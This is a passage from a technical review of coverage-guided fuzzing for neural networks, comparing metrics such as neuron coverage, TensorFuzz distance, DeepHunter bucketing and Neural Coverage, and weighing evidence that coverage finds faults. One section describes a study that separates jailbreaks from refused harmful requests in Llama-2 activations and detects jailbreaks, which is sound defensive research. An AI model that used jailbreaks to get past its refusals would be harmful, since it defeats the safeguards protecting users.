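The number of neurons depends on the tool. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in 176 layers of the image classifier ResNet-50, whereas Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, count 27,560 in 54 layers. Tools can also differ in how they compute a measure. By definition, top-k coverage cannot fall as k increases, and it must be 100% once k exceeds the size of the largest layer. Usman and colleagues report that it drops from 89% at k = 10 to 1% at k = 1,000 on LeNet-1, so their tool evidently computes something else. Coverage percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

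### Surprise relative to the training data

The metrics so far measure one neuron at a time or rank the neurons in a layer. Kim and Feldt (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead compare an input's activations as a whole with those from the training data. The greater the difference, the more surprising the input. They want test inputs that are surprising, but not so surprising that they are irrelevant to the model's task.

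The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to compute an input's surprise. One estimates how likely the input's activations are, given those of the training inputs, and treats unlikely activations as surprising. The other measures the distance between the input's activations and the training ones.

Surprise has no natural maximum. To turn it into coverage, the tester picks an upper limit U and divides the values from 0 to U into m equal buckets:

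```
Surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the surprise value of some input in T) / m
```

With an upper limit of U = 10 and m = 5 buckets, each bucket is 2 wide. Inputs with surprise values of 0.7 and 1.5 fall into the first bucket, and one with a value of 4.4 falls into the third. An input with a value of 23 is above the limit, so it is considered too strange to be useful and isn't counted. These four inputs fill two of the five buckets, so coverage is 40%. But the metric reduces each input to a single number, so it cannot distinguish two inputs that are equally far from the training data in different directions. A fuzzer that keeps an input only when it fills a new bucket can also keep at most m inputs.

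### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, also uses distance, but it compares a new input with the ones the fuzzer has already kept. It records a chosen set of activations for each input as a vector, or list of numbers, and measures the straight-line distance to the nearest stored vector. If the distance exceeds a threshold L, the input counts as new coverage and joins the corpus.

In the two-pixel network described earlier, the first layer turns the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) into the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are about 2.8 apart. With L = 1, TensorFuzz keeps both. The input (3.5, 1) produces (2.5, 0), only 0.5 from the first vector, so TensorFuzz discards it. The input (6, 1) produces (5, 0), which is 3 away from its nearest neighbour, so TensorFuzz keeps it. The input (7, 5) is a much brighter picture than (3, 1) but produces the same activations, so it adds no coverage.

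Comparing each new vector with every stored one would slow the fuzzer down as the corpus grew, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search from a library called FLANN. This search can miss a close neighbour, in which case the fuzzer adds a near-duplicate to the corpus. Odena and Goodfellow suggest a kind of Bloom filter, a compact lookup table, as a possibly faster alternative, though it would sometimes reject a new input.

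The tester must also decide which activations to record. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by recording only the logits, which are the raw class scores before softmax, or only the layer before them. A digit recogniser has ten logits. A fuzzer that records only the logits uses the model's outputs, as in the previous section, but it rewards outputs that differ from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to an error.

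To pick the next input to mutate, TensorFuzz favours recent additions. If it added input *k* to the corpus at time t_k, the probability of choosing that input at time t is:

```
p(k) = e^(t_k − t) / (sum of e^(t_j − t) over every input j in the corpus)
```

For three inputs added at times 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Odena and Goodfellow reason that a recent input is more likely to lead to new coverage and that this advantage fades with time. But the current time t cancels out of the fraction, so the newest input keeps its 67% until another one joins the corpus, and a fuzzer that finds no new coverage keeps returning to the same input. Choosing uniformly at random worked acceptably, but more slowly.

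TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, optionally limiting how much any pixel's value can differ from the original seed. It mutates text by inserting, deleting or replacing one character at a random position.

### Three experiments against random search

In their first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for numerical errors. They trained a small digit classifier to 98% accuracy with a deliberately unsafe implementation of its loss function, so that some inputs might produce NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined operations such as zero times infinity. No image in the dataset produced NaN, but TensorFuzz found an input that did in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient would not help much here, because you can't tell from an ordinary number how close it is to becoming NaN.

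The second experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy cut down to 16 bits, a common way to make models smaller and faster. Both gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4 and recorded activations only from the 32-bit model. It found a disagreement for about 70% of the images tried, while random search found none with the same number of mutations. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 can turn a black background fairly grey, though Odena and Goodfellow expected nearly all the changed images to remain recognisable.

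The third TensorFuzz experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare, one character at a time. The goal was to find opening strings that made the model repeat a word too often or produce one of ten banned words. The coverage vector was the model's internal state after reading the opening string. Resetting the random seed before each sample ensured that the same string always gave the same continuation. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the banned words, and random search got it to produce one. Both methods also found strings that made it repeat a word too often.

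All three results favour TensorFuzz, but the models were small even for 2018, and the first fault was planted. The language-model comparison used only one run of each method, so the difference of six words to one could partly be luck. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the coverage signal. If random search mutated only the original seeds, TensorFuzz could have reached inputs further from those seeds just because it applied one mutation on top of another. A fairer baseline would build up mutations in the same way but choose at random which inputs to keep.

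### How DeepHunter keeps the corpus small

In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) use the term "flooded feedback" for when nearly every input counts as new. This happens easily with one *DeepGauge* metric, which counts combinations of the most active neurons in all layers. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through a large image classifier, they found 4,999 different combinations.

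DeepHunter divides the range of each neuron's values into equal buckets and treats all values in a bucket as the same. If neuron 1 in the example above has already produced 2.5, outputs of 2.49 and 2.7 add no coverage. AFL's buckets for loop counts use the same idea. Bucketing also limits the size of the corpus, because each added input has to fill at least one empty bucket. Four neurons with four buckets each allow at most 16 additions, but ResNet-50 with 1,000 buckets per neuron would have 94 million buckets, which is too many for the limit to matter much.

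DeepHunter applies the test to batches of images, since a network can process many at once. If a batch increases coverage, the whole batch goes into the corpus, including images that contributed nothing. When choosing what to mutate next, DeepHunter favours batches it has used less often:

```
P(batch) = 1 − (times used) / γ, but never less than p_min
```

With γ = 10 and p_min = 0.2, a new batch has a probability of 1, which falls to 0.5 after five uses. From the eighth use onward it stays at 0.2, so old batches can always be chosen again.

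To keep the labels valid, DeepHunter allows each image only one geometric change, such as a rotation or a shift, over its whole history. It can change brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, within limits on the total change.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven image classifiers for 24 hours with each of six metrics. On average, k-multisection coverage rose from 28.8% to 75.8%, but neuron coverage rose only from 28.3% to 33.9%. The ResNet-20 run shows that a signal as coarse as neuron coverage can hold a search back. After 24 batches, no mutation covered another neuron, so the corpus stopped growing. From then on, DeepHunter could only make single changes to images it already had, and it found no errors. With each of the other five metrics, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 errors on the same network. The comparison had no unguided run, so it doesn't show whether those metrics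 helped.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues object to measuring neurons separately, because the neurons in a layer work together. If the activations of two neurons have always risen and fallen together, an input that raises one and lowers the other causes new behaviour. A metric that checks each neuron alone can miss this if both values are within their usual ranges.

Neural Coverage (NLC) uses the covariance matrix of each layer's neuron outputs. For a layer of m neurons, this is an m × m matrix with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. A neuron's variance is the average squared difference between its outputs and their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

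```
NLC of a layer   = (sum of the absolute values of all entries in the matrix) / m²
NLC of a network = sum of the NLC of its layers
```

In the two-pixel network, the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) give each neuron a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two neurons is −1. The absolute values of the four entries of the covariance matrix add up to 4, and dividing by 2² gives an NLC of 1.

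NLC needs no threshold or number of sections. It also does not need to store earlier inputs. For each layer, the tool remembers how many inputs it has counted, their mean and their covariance matrix, which is enough to work out the new matrix when another batch arrives. For *a* old inputs and *b* new ones:

```
new matrix = (a × old matrix + b × batch matrix) / (a + b)
             + a × b × (difference of means)(difference of means)ᵀ / (a + b)²
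```

The second term adds spread when the new batch is centred somewhere else.

### The 2026 review of Neural Coverage

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage metric. Jinhan Kim also led the work on surprise adequacy, a competing approach, which could bias the critique, but most of the objections are easy to check by hand.

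Coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test, but the variance of a neuron's outputs can. If a neuron outputs +10 on one input and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two inputs.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so they update the score only when an input raises it and ignore other inputs. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times on three image classifiers. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on small photographs and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Test order doesn't affect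 the final neuron coverage score, because a covered neuron stays covered.

The rule can also discard combinations that NLC was meant to detect. In the two-pixel example, the tests have produced (2, 0) and (0, 2), so one neuron has always been high while the other was low. Adding (2, 2) and (0, 0) would cover the cases where both are high or both are low, but it would also bring the covariance to zero and lower NLC from 1 to 0.5, so the tool would discard both inputs.

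Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume the activations spread over. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. In the example, it rises from 0 to 1 when the missing combinations are added. It takes more computation on large layers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would not fix the other problems. For instance, it can still fall when new inputs lie close to the mean.

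They also found that the last layer contributes over 89% of the total score for every model and dataset they tested. Adding up the layers' scores lets the layer with the largest values dominate, although NLC is supposed to reflect all layers. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. The missing limit matters less for fuzzing, where the signal only has to help compare inputs, and Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can be useful for guiding test generation.

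Their other main criticism is of the evidence that NLC is better than earlier metrics. Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by assumed diversity, then checked which metrics reproduced the ranking. They ranked a full test set above sets made from only 100 of its items by adding noise to images or shuffling the words of texts. On a model that classifies film reviews, the full set scored 1,280 on NLC, and the two artificial sets scored 133 and 11. On most other metrics, the larger artificial set scored highest.

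Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how one measures it, and that a network may respond differently to noisy copies that look alike to people. They compared the overall distribution of activations in sets of noisy copies with that in the full test set. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images diverged from the full set by only about 0.00006, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster of similar ones diverged by 0.011. This undermines the assumed ranking but does not establish the reverse, since two sets can have similar average activations without being equally diverse.

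Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that slightly perturbed images should score lower than the full test set if the model still labelled them correctly. Kim and colleagues tried both on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a model. The perturbed images exposed 46 of them, and the ordinary test set exposed 44. The gap is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

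### Storage, access and repeatability

The memory a fuzzer needs depends on what its coverage metric stores. Neuron coverage takes one bit per neuron, or about 12 kilobytes for the 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50. With 10,000 sections per neuron, k-multisection coverage takes about 118 megabytes. TensorFuzz stores a vector for every input it keeps. A vector of ten logits takes 40 bytes at 32-bit precision, but all the activations of ResNet-50 would take about 376 kilobytes per input, or 3.8 gigabytes for a corpus of 10,000 inputs. Two of the surprise metrics compare each new input with the activations of the whole training set. A later version avoids this by storing only a mean and a covariance matrix for the training data. NLC also stores a matrix, which grows with the square of the layer's size. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes. Large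 language models need even more memory, as the next section discusses.

All these metrics also require access to the network's internal values. Guo and colleagues classify 73.4% of the coverage criteria they surveyed as grey-box, meaning that the tester can read some internal values but does not need the weights or gradients. Another 13.9% require full access, and 12.7% use only inputs and outputs. The section and boundary metrics also require the training data to set their ranges, and surprise metrics require it as a reference, but developers who release a model's weights don't always release the data.

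Small rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor (GPU) matter more when each neuron's range is divided into finer sections. If a range is 4 wide and has 10,000 sections, each section is 0.0004 wide, so a shift of one millionth would move about one neuron in 400 into a neighbouring section, or roughly 235 neurons in ResNet-50. Some of those sections may not have been covered before, so the fuzzer can record new coverage from an input it has already run. A distance threshold well above the rounding errors avoids most of these false discoveries.

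### Fuzzing in batches on a GPU

Much of the time needed to measure coverage is due to how the tools are written. Yuan and colleagues found that published implementations mostly processed neurons in loops, and that over 80% of fuzzing time with them went to calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster. The other 20% or so of the fuzzing time would not change, so a fuzzer would run about five times faster overall.

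*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) describes a fuzzer that runs its whole loop as batched tensor operations. TensorFuzz already ran the network on batches, but it mutated inputs outside the GPU framework and checked their coverage one at a time. The new fuzzer draws a batch of seeds, mutates them together and returns any pixel that exceeds its limit to the allowed range. It then runs the network once on the whole batch. For each layer, it builds a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, marking where the activation exceeded a threshold. It compares this table with its record of covered neurons and keeps the inputs that reached new ones, along with any that changed the label. It later selects inputs in proportion to a score, which is 10 for new coverage and 100 for a changed label.

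Zhang and Sui compared this with their own version of a fuzzer that handles one input at a time, on networks with 0.9 to 3.8 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Batch size | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 5× |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 99–100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 34× |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 40× |

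About 11 inputs per second is slow for such a small network on a modern GPU, so fixed overhead outside the network's arithmetic probably took most of the time in the unbatched version. Batching spreads that overhead over many inputs. The gain over a better-optimised fuzzer might be smaller.

The batched fuzzer also reported more label changes, for example 75,208 instead of 19,229 on traffic signs. Zhang and Sui attribute this mainly to speed, since both fuzzers reached 100% neuron coverage there. Their figures suggest that the coverage signal contributed little to the increase. At 417.9 inputs per second, three runs of 60 seconds produce about 75,200 inputs, so almost every input the batched fuzzer generated changed the label. Half of its mutation steps followed the gradient toward an error, and it strongly favoured inputs that had already caused one.

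## Does neuron coverage lead to faults?

Researchers who measure activation coverage generally assume that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Ma and colleagues, for instance, wrote that a higher score on their metrics potentially indicates a better chance of detecting defects. Fuzzing depends on the narrower claim that generated variants with new coverage are better starting points for finding faults than variants picked at random. Few experiments test this claim directly. Most compare finished test sets or retrained networks, and their results since 2018 have been largely negative.

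### Full coverage with errors left to find

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that Sun and colleagues brought neuron coverage close to 100% with 25 random digit images, but that these images still missed multiple errors in the network. A fuzzer starting from those images would have errors left to find but almost no new coverage to guide it.

Sun and colleagues proposed stricter criteria, modelled on a rule for ordinary software that tests must show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Their sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign too. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried this metric on 200 test sets of 1,000 small photographs. The sets contained different shares of adversarial inputs,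 which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage, with a rank correlation of −0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment used only one network and one attack because sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute. But none of the five metrics in the paper that were faster to compute showed even a moderate positive correlation.

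### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised coverage and measured how the tests changed. They added a term to two standard gradient attacks to reward more even activations within a layer, which pushes more neurons above the threshold. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage for six image classifiers and two driving networks, starting each set from 100 images.

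They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the tests: the share of images the network got wrong, how realistic the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes.

| Property | Correlations calculated | Strongly in favour of coverage (0.7 or more) | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 64 | 2 | 33 |
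| Realism | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of predictions | 64 | 3 | 21 |

A threshold of 0.7 is high, and a fuzzer could benefit from a weaker correlation. But only 23 of the correlations for errors found were positive (the other 8 had no defined value), so higher coverage did not consistently go with more errors.

The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the coverage term and on 35% at its highest weight. Some decline is to be expected, because the search had to raise coverage as well as cause an error. A fuzzer that only keeps inputs with new coverage does not make this trade-off, so the experiment is stronger evidence against maximising coverage than against using it to decide which inputs to keep.

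Maximising coverage can also distort a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until coverage rose by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8. Ordinary images of an 8 activate more neurons than those of most other digits, so making other digits resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

The team also examined images from DeepXplore and from *DeepTest* (2017), a coverage-guided tool for driving networks. Many road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angle as the label, although nobody could choose a steering angle from a white image.

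### Coverage compared with gradients

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer described earlier, with PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient while limiting the total change to an image. DeepHunter found errors, but its images usually differed more, and more visibly, from the originals than PGD's did. Images that fooled the network did not necessarily raise coverage. Yan and colleagues compare testing with heavily altered images to giving a program inputs that violate its stated requirements, where a failure reveals little about the program's quality.

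DeepHunter alters images with changes such as blurring and rotation, while PGD makes small adjustments to individual pixels. Retraining networks on images from coverage-guided tools made them more resistant to the same kinds of change but not to PGD, and retraining on PGD images made them more resistant to PGD but not to the other changes. The comparison is a good reason to use gradients to find small harmful changes, but it does not show how DeepHunter would perform with the same mutations and no coverage signal.

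*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended this work. Gradient methods again exposed significantly more failures. Inputs that increased coverage were not significantly better for retraining than other inputs.

Yan and colleagues had tested the benefit of retraining in another way. From a large pool of adversarial images, they selected the 250 that raised coverage most and added them to the training data, repeating this ten times. They trained a network on each resulting dataset and measured its resistance to attack in eleven ways. Coverage rose at every step, but no coverage metric had a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, with any measure of resistance.

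### Robustness and distinct faults

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had reached a similar result with 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 classifiers, then made three retrained versions of each, using adversarial images from a different attack for each version. One of their robustness scores estimates the size of the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29.

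That figure compares different networks on the same standard test images. Networks in which those images activate more neurons are not more robust, but a tester wants to know whether one test set finds more faults than another in the same network. The retraining results are more relevant. Networks whose coverage rose more when Dong and colleagues added adversarial images to the tests did not become more robust. The researchers suggest this is because a programmer can fix one bug and leave the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining may produce what is practically a new model.

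Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the relationship with faults more directly by correlating seven coverage metrics with their count of distinct faults, rather than total errors, on selected test sets. They concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Distance-based surprise coverage did not correlate significantly with faults for any network or dataset. They ran the same experiment on image diversity, which they prefer as a guide.

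### Why earlier results looked better

The first coverage-guided tools found thousands of errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this mainly to searches already designed to find errors. DeepXplore's gradient search for disagreement is an example. The paper also found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage metrics divide up, while natural images occupied very little of it. If errors are almost everywhere, a tester will probably find some in a new region, but could also have found some in the old one.

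A related flaw affects experiments that add adversarial inputs to a test set and measure the rise in coverage. The model gets these inputs wrong, but they have also been altered, and the alteration alone could raise coverage. Yuan and colleagues suspected that this was why boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and one surprise metric seemed to detect errors in their experiments. Adding similarly altered inputs that the model still handles correctly would show whether the alteration alone raises coverage.

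### Errors and harmless noise in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this check on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their main results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion), which are all old and small by current standards. The tasks included classifying news, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and translating and summarising text.

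They used the metrics from the previous section that were practical at this size: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and two versions of NLC. They added causality-aware coverage, which counts the neuron connections for which the tests provide evidence of a causal effect. Varying the thresholds and numbers of sections gave 11 settings per model, or 33 configurations across three models.

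For each classification task, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered versions that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. The table shows some results for decoder-only models such as Llama 2, which generate text one token at a time.

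| Metric | Increase from harmless noise (percentage points) | Increase from errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Harmless typos raise boundary coverage almost as much as errors do, so the right-hand column alone doesn't show that boundary coverage is good at detecting errors. Over all configurations, Ren and colleagues put the additional increase from errors at about 0.32%, though they also give 0.28%, and the rounded values in their table average 0.23 percentage points. By the table's values, noise alone produced about 95% as much new coverage as errors did.

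The difference is probably real for some metrics. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues could test, though in none of those involving NLC. But a fuzzer that selects inputs by coverage would keep nearly as many harmless typos as errors.

Their measurements may understate the difference because they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which could hide a strong response to a single misspelt word.

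### Coverage and diversity

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger altered set and then the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. On BERT, for example, boundary coverage was 50%, 42% and 32%. Most exceptions involved NLC, which can fall when a tester adds inputs, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that all three sets covered nearly everything.

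The expected order is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues criticised a similar one in the evidence for NLC. A test based on classes relies less on this assumption. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 configurations.

### Fuzzing with and without coverage

Ren and colleagues also tested coverage as a guide for fuzzing. They generated 10,000 variants from 1,000 seed texts by substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided fuzzer kept a variant for further mutation if it raised coverage, while the baseline applied random mutations to the seed texts.

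| Coverage signal | Variants that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 | Gain over random mutation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 |

The combined signal produced an error rate 4.56 percentage points higher than random mutation did, a relative increase of 29%. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors, which could easily be due to chance. On translation and summarisation, random mutation lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, by 7.11%, and the combined signal lowered it by 10.65%.

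This is some of the most favourable evidence for coverage guidance, but it is unclear what caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues say that the three metrics capture complementary aspects of model behaviour. By definition, however, any input that raises strong-activation coverage takes a new neuron above its training range, so it also raises boundary coverage. Adding strong-activation coverage therefore cannot make the fuzzer keep extra inputs. The rise from 1,815 to 2,045 must come from neuron coverage, which had almost no effect by itself, or from variation between runs. Ren and colleagues report no significance test for this experiment.

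The guided fuzzer could also apply one mutation on top of another, whereas the baseline appears to have mutated only the original texts. TensorFuzz's comparison with random search may have had the same weakness. A text with several changes is more likely to get a different answer, whether or not coverage is a good way to choose which intermediate versions to keep. Its meaning is also more likely to have changed, so some of the new answers may be correct. For example, changing the tense of a sentence can affect whether it follows from another.

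Measuring coverage also takes time. The guided runs on classification tasks took between 97 and 265 seconds, but no time is reported for the baseline. At its error rate of 15.89%, random mutation would need about 12,900 variants to match the combined signal's 2,045 errors. If it can generate and run the additional 2,900 variants in less time than the coverage calculations take, it is the better method. For translation and summarisation, the run with all three metrics took more than two hours.

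### Storing the activations of a language model

The storage needed to measure neuron coverage rises steeply with model size. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query, to store the hidden states (the activations passed between a model's layers) for 8,000 queries. Those queries amounted to 0.0002% of the training data.

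Zhou and colleagues therefore excluded the section, boundary, strong-activation and surprise metrics, which need the training data. They kept neuron coverage, the two top-k metrics, TensorFuzz's distance measure, and NLC without its initial pass over the training data.

Ren and colleagues did use boundary coverage, but their results raise doubts about the neuron ranges behind it. Ordinary texts already scored 45% to 50% on their classification tasks, compared with 0.9% and 5.6% for the standard image test sets that Usman and colleagues measured. If ordinary inputs take neurons past about half of their boundaries, the ranges probably came from too little data, and values outside them are hardly corner cases.

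### Separating known inputs and finding unknown faults

Even so, a language model's activations contain a lot of information about its inputs. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat 200 each of ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model refuses, and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests altered to get past the refusal. They then clustered the hidden states without using these labels. Refused requests and jailbreaks fell into the same cluster in the early layers but had separated by the last layers, while ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. A detector based on activations distinguished jailbreaks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%.

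The jailbreaks in the clustering experiment all came from one method, so their cluster may partly reflect traces of that method. But even perfect separation would not make coverage a good guide for a fuzzer.

Suppose a model has two activations. Ordinary queries produce values near (1, 1) and known jailbreaks produce values near (9, 1). A detector with labelled examples of both can tell them apart by checking whether the first activation is above 5. A coverage-guided fuzzer has no labels, so it counts any input as new if its activations are far enough from those of earlier inputs. A variant at (5, 1) is halfway to the jailbreaks, while one at (1, 5) may not lead to any fault, but the fuzzer treats them as equally new because both are 4 away from the ordinary queries. A real model has thousands of activations, so most new directions could be irrelevant to finding faults.

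The fuzzer can also miss a fault when the input's activations are close to ones it has already seen. If an ordinary-looking question gets a false answer and produces activations of (1.1, 1.2), a fuzzer with a distance threshold of 1 would discard the question as a near-duplicate. An oracle might still report the false answer, but coverage would not have helped find it or led the fuzzer to look for similar ones.

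Activations can guide a search only if inputs that produce new ones are closer to failure than equally altered inputs that don't. The experiment with harmless noise found very little difference in closeness to failure between the two groups.

### Diversity as a defence of coverage

Some defenders of coverage value it mainly as a measure of diversity. *DeepTest* reported that neuron coverage varied with a driving network's steering angle and differed significantly between left and right turns. It concluded that coverage can approximate the diversity of inputs and outputs, and so help find unusual cases. Ren and colleagues' results on mixed classes support the claim about diversity. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample of texts when a developer can label only a few.

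This use is reasonable, but it does not justify maximising coverage. A varied test set tends to have high coverage, but high coverage does not guarantee variety. When Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage on a balanced set of digits, they turned nearly half of them into apparent 8s. A tester who wants variety can also measure it directly in the inputs, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do.

### Better units than neurons

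Another defence is that single neurons are the wrong thing to count. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) estimates how important each part of a network is and uses these estimates to judge how varied a test set is in meaning. Ren and colleagues left this metric out because it requires tracing relevance back through the layers, which they think is often impractical in testing.

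Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC, which measures neurons jointly, correlated strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. In the language models, however, adding errors never raised the original version of NLC, and neither version responded significantly more to errors than to noise.

Causality-aware coverage is more promising. It responded significantly more to errors than to noise in all three groups of models, though the differences were only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. According to Zhou and colleagues, it takes hundreds of times as long to run as neuron coverage. Ren and colleagues did not try using it to guide fuzzing.

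Features from sparse autoencoders are another candidate. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. A fuzzer could count the features that its inputs have activated. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues review such a metric, so their results provide no evidence for or against it. Like the other metrics, it would have to respond more to errors than to harmless noise, and help a fuzzer find more faults than an unguided one finds in the same time.

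## How does coverage feedback work on deep learning libraries?

PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular deep learning libraries, consist largely of C++ code, so a fuzzer can measure branch coverage in them much as AFL does in other programs. The fuzzer first has to produce calls that the library accepts, or it covers little besides the code that rejects bad calls.

### From a Python call to a kernel

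Most people use deep learning libraries from Python. A call such as `torch.add(a, b)` passes through a layer of Python and C++ that interprets the arguments, and then runs a kernel, the routine that does the arithmetic. An operation usually has one kernel for the CPU and another for the GPU. Researchers in this field use "API" to mean a single function that users can call.

Besides the values in a call, a fuzzer that tests a library can change the sizes, data types and options, and these affect which code runs. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as an example. PyTorch can add tensors of different shapes if, counting back from the last dimension, the sizes at each position are equal, one of them is 1, or one tensor has no dimensions left. The shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) meet this rule, but (3, 4) and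 (2, 4) do not, because 3 and 2 differ and neither is 1, so adding them takes the branch that raises an error.

### The constraints on Conv2D

TensorFlow's Conv2D operation slides a small filter over a batch of images. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, list six main constraints on a call:

- The image tensor has four dimensions.
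- Its data type is one of six.
- The filter tensor also has four dimensions.
- The filter's third dimension is as large as the image tensor's last one, which holds the channels (such as red, green and blue).
- The strides, which set how far the filter moves at each step, are a list of four numbers.
- The first and last strides are 1.

Suppose a fuzzer picks the data type from 20 options, the number of dimensions of each tensor and the number of strides from 0 to 4, and every size and stride from 16 values. The chance of meeting all six constraints, in the order above, is:

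```
1/5 × 6/20 × 1/5 × 1/16 × 1/5 × (1/16 × 1/16) ≈ 1 in 1.7 million
```

This fuzzer already builds well-formed tensors rather than raw bytes. Naziri and colleagues found that random inputs were valid 13.9% of the time on average. Simpler operations are much easier to call with valid inputs, and the rate was 66% for PyTorch's ReLU but zero for TensorFlow's matrix inverse.

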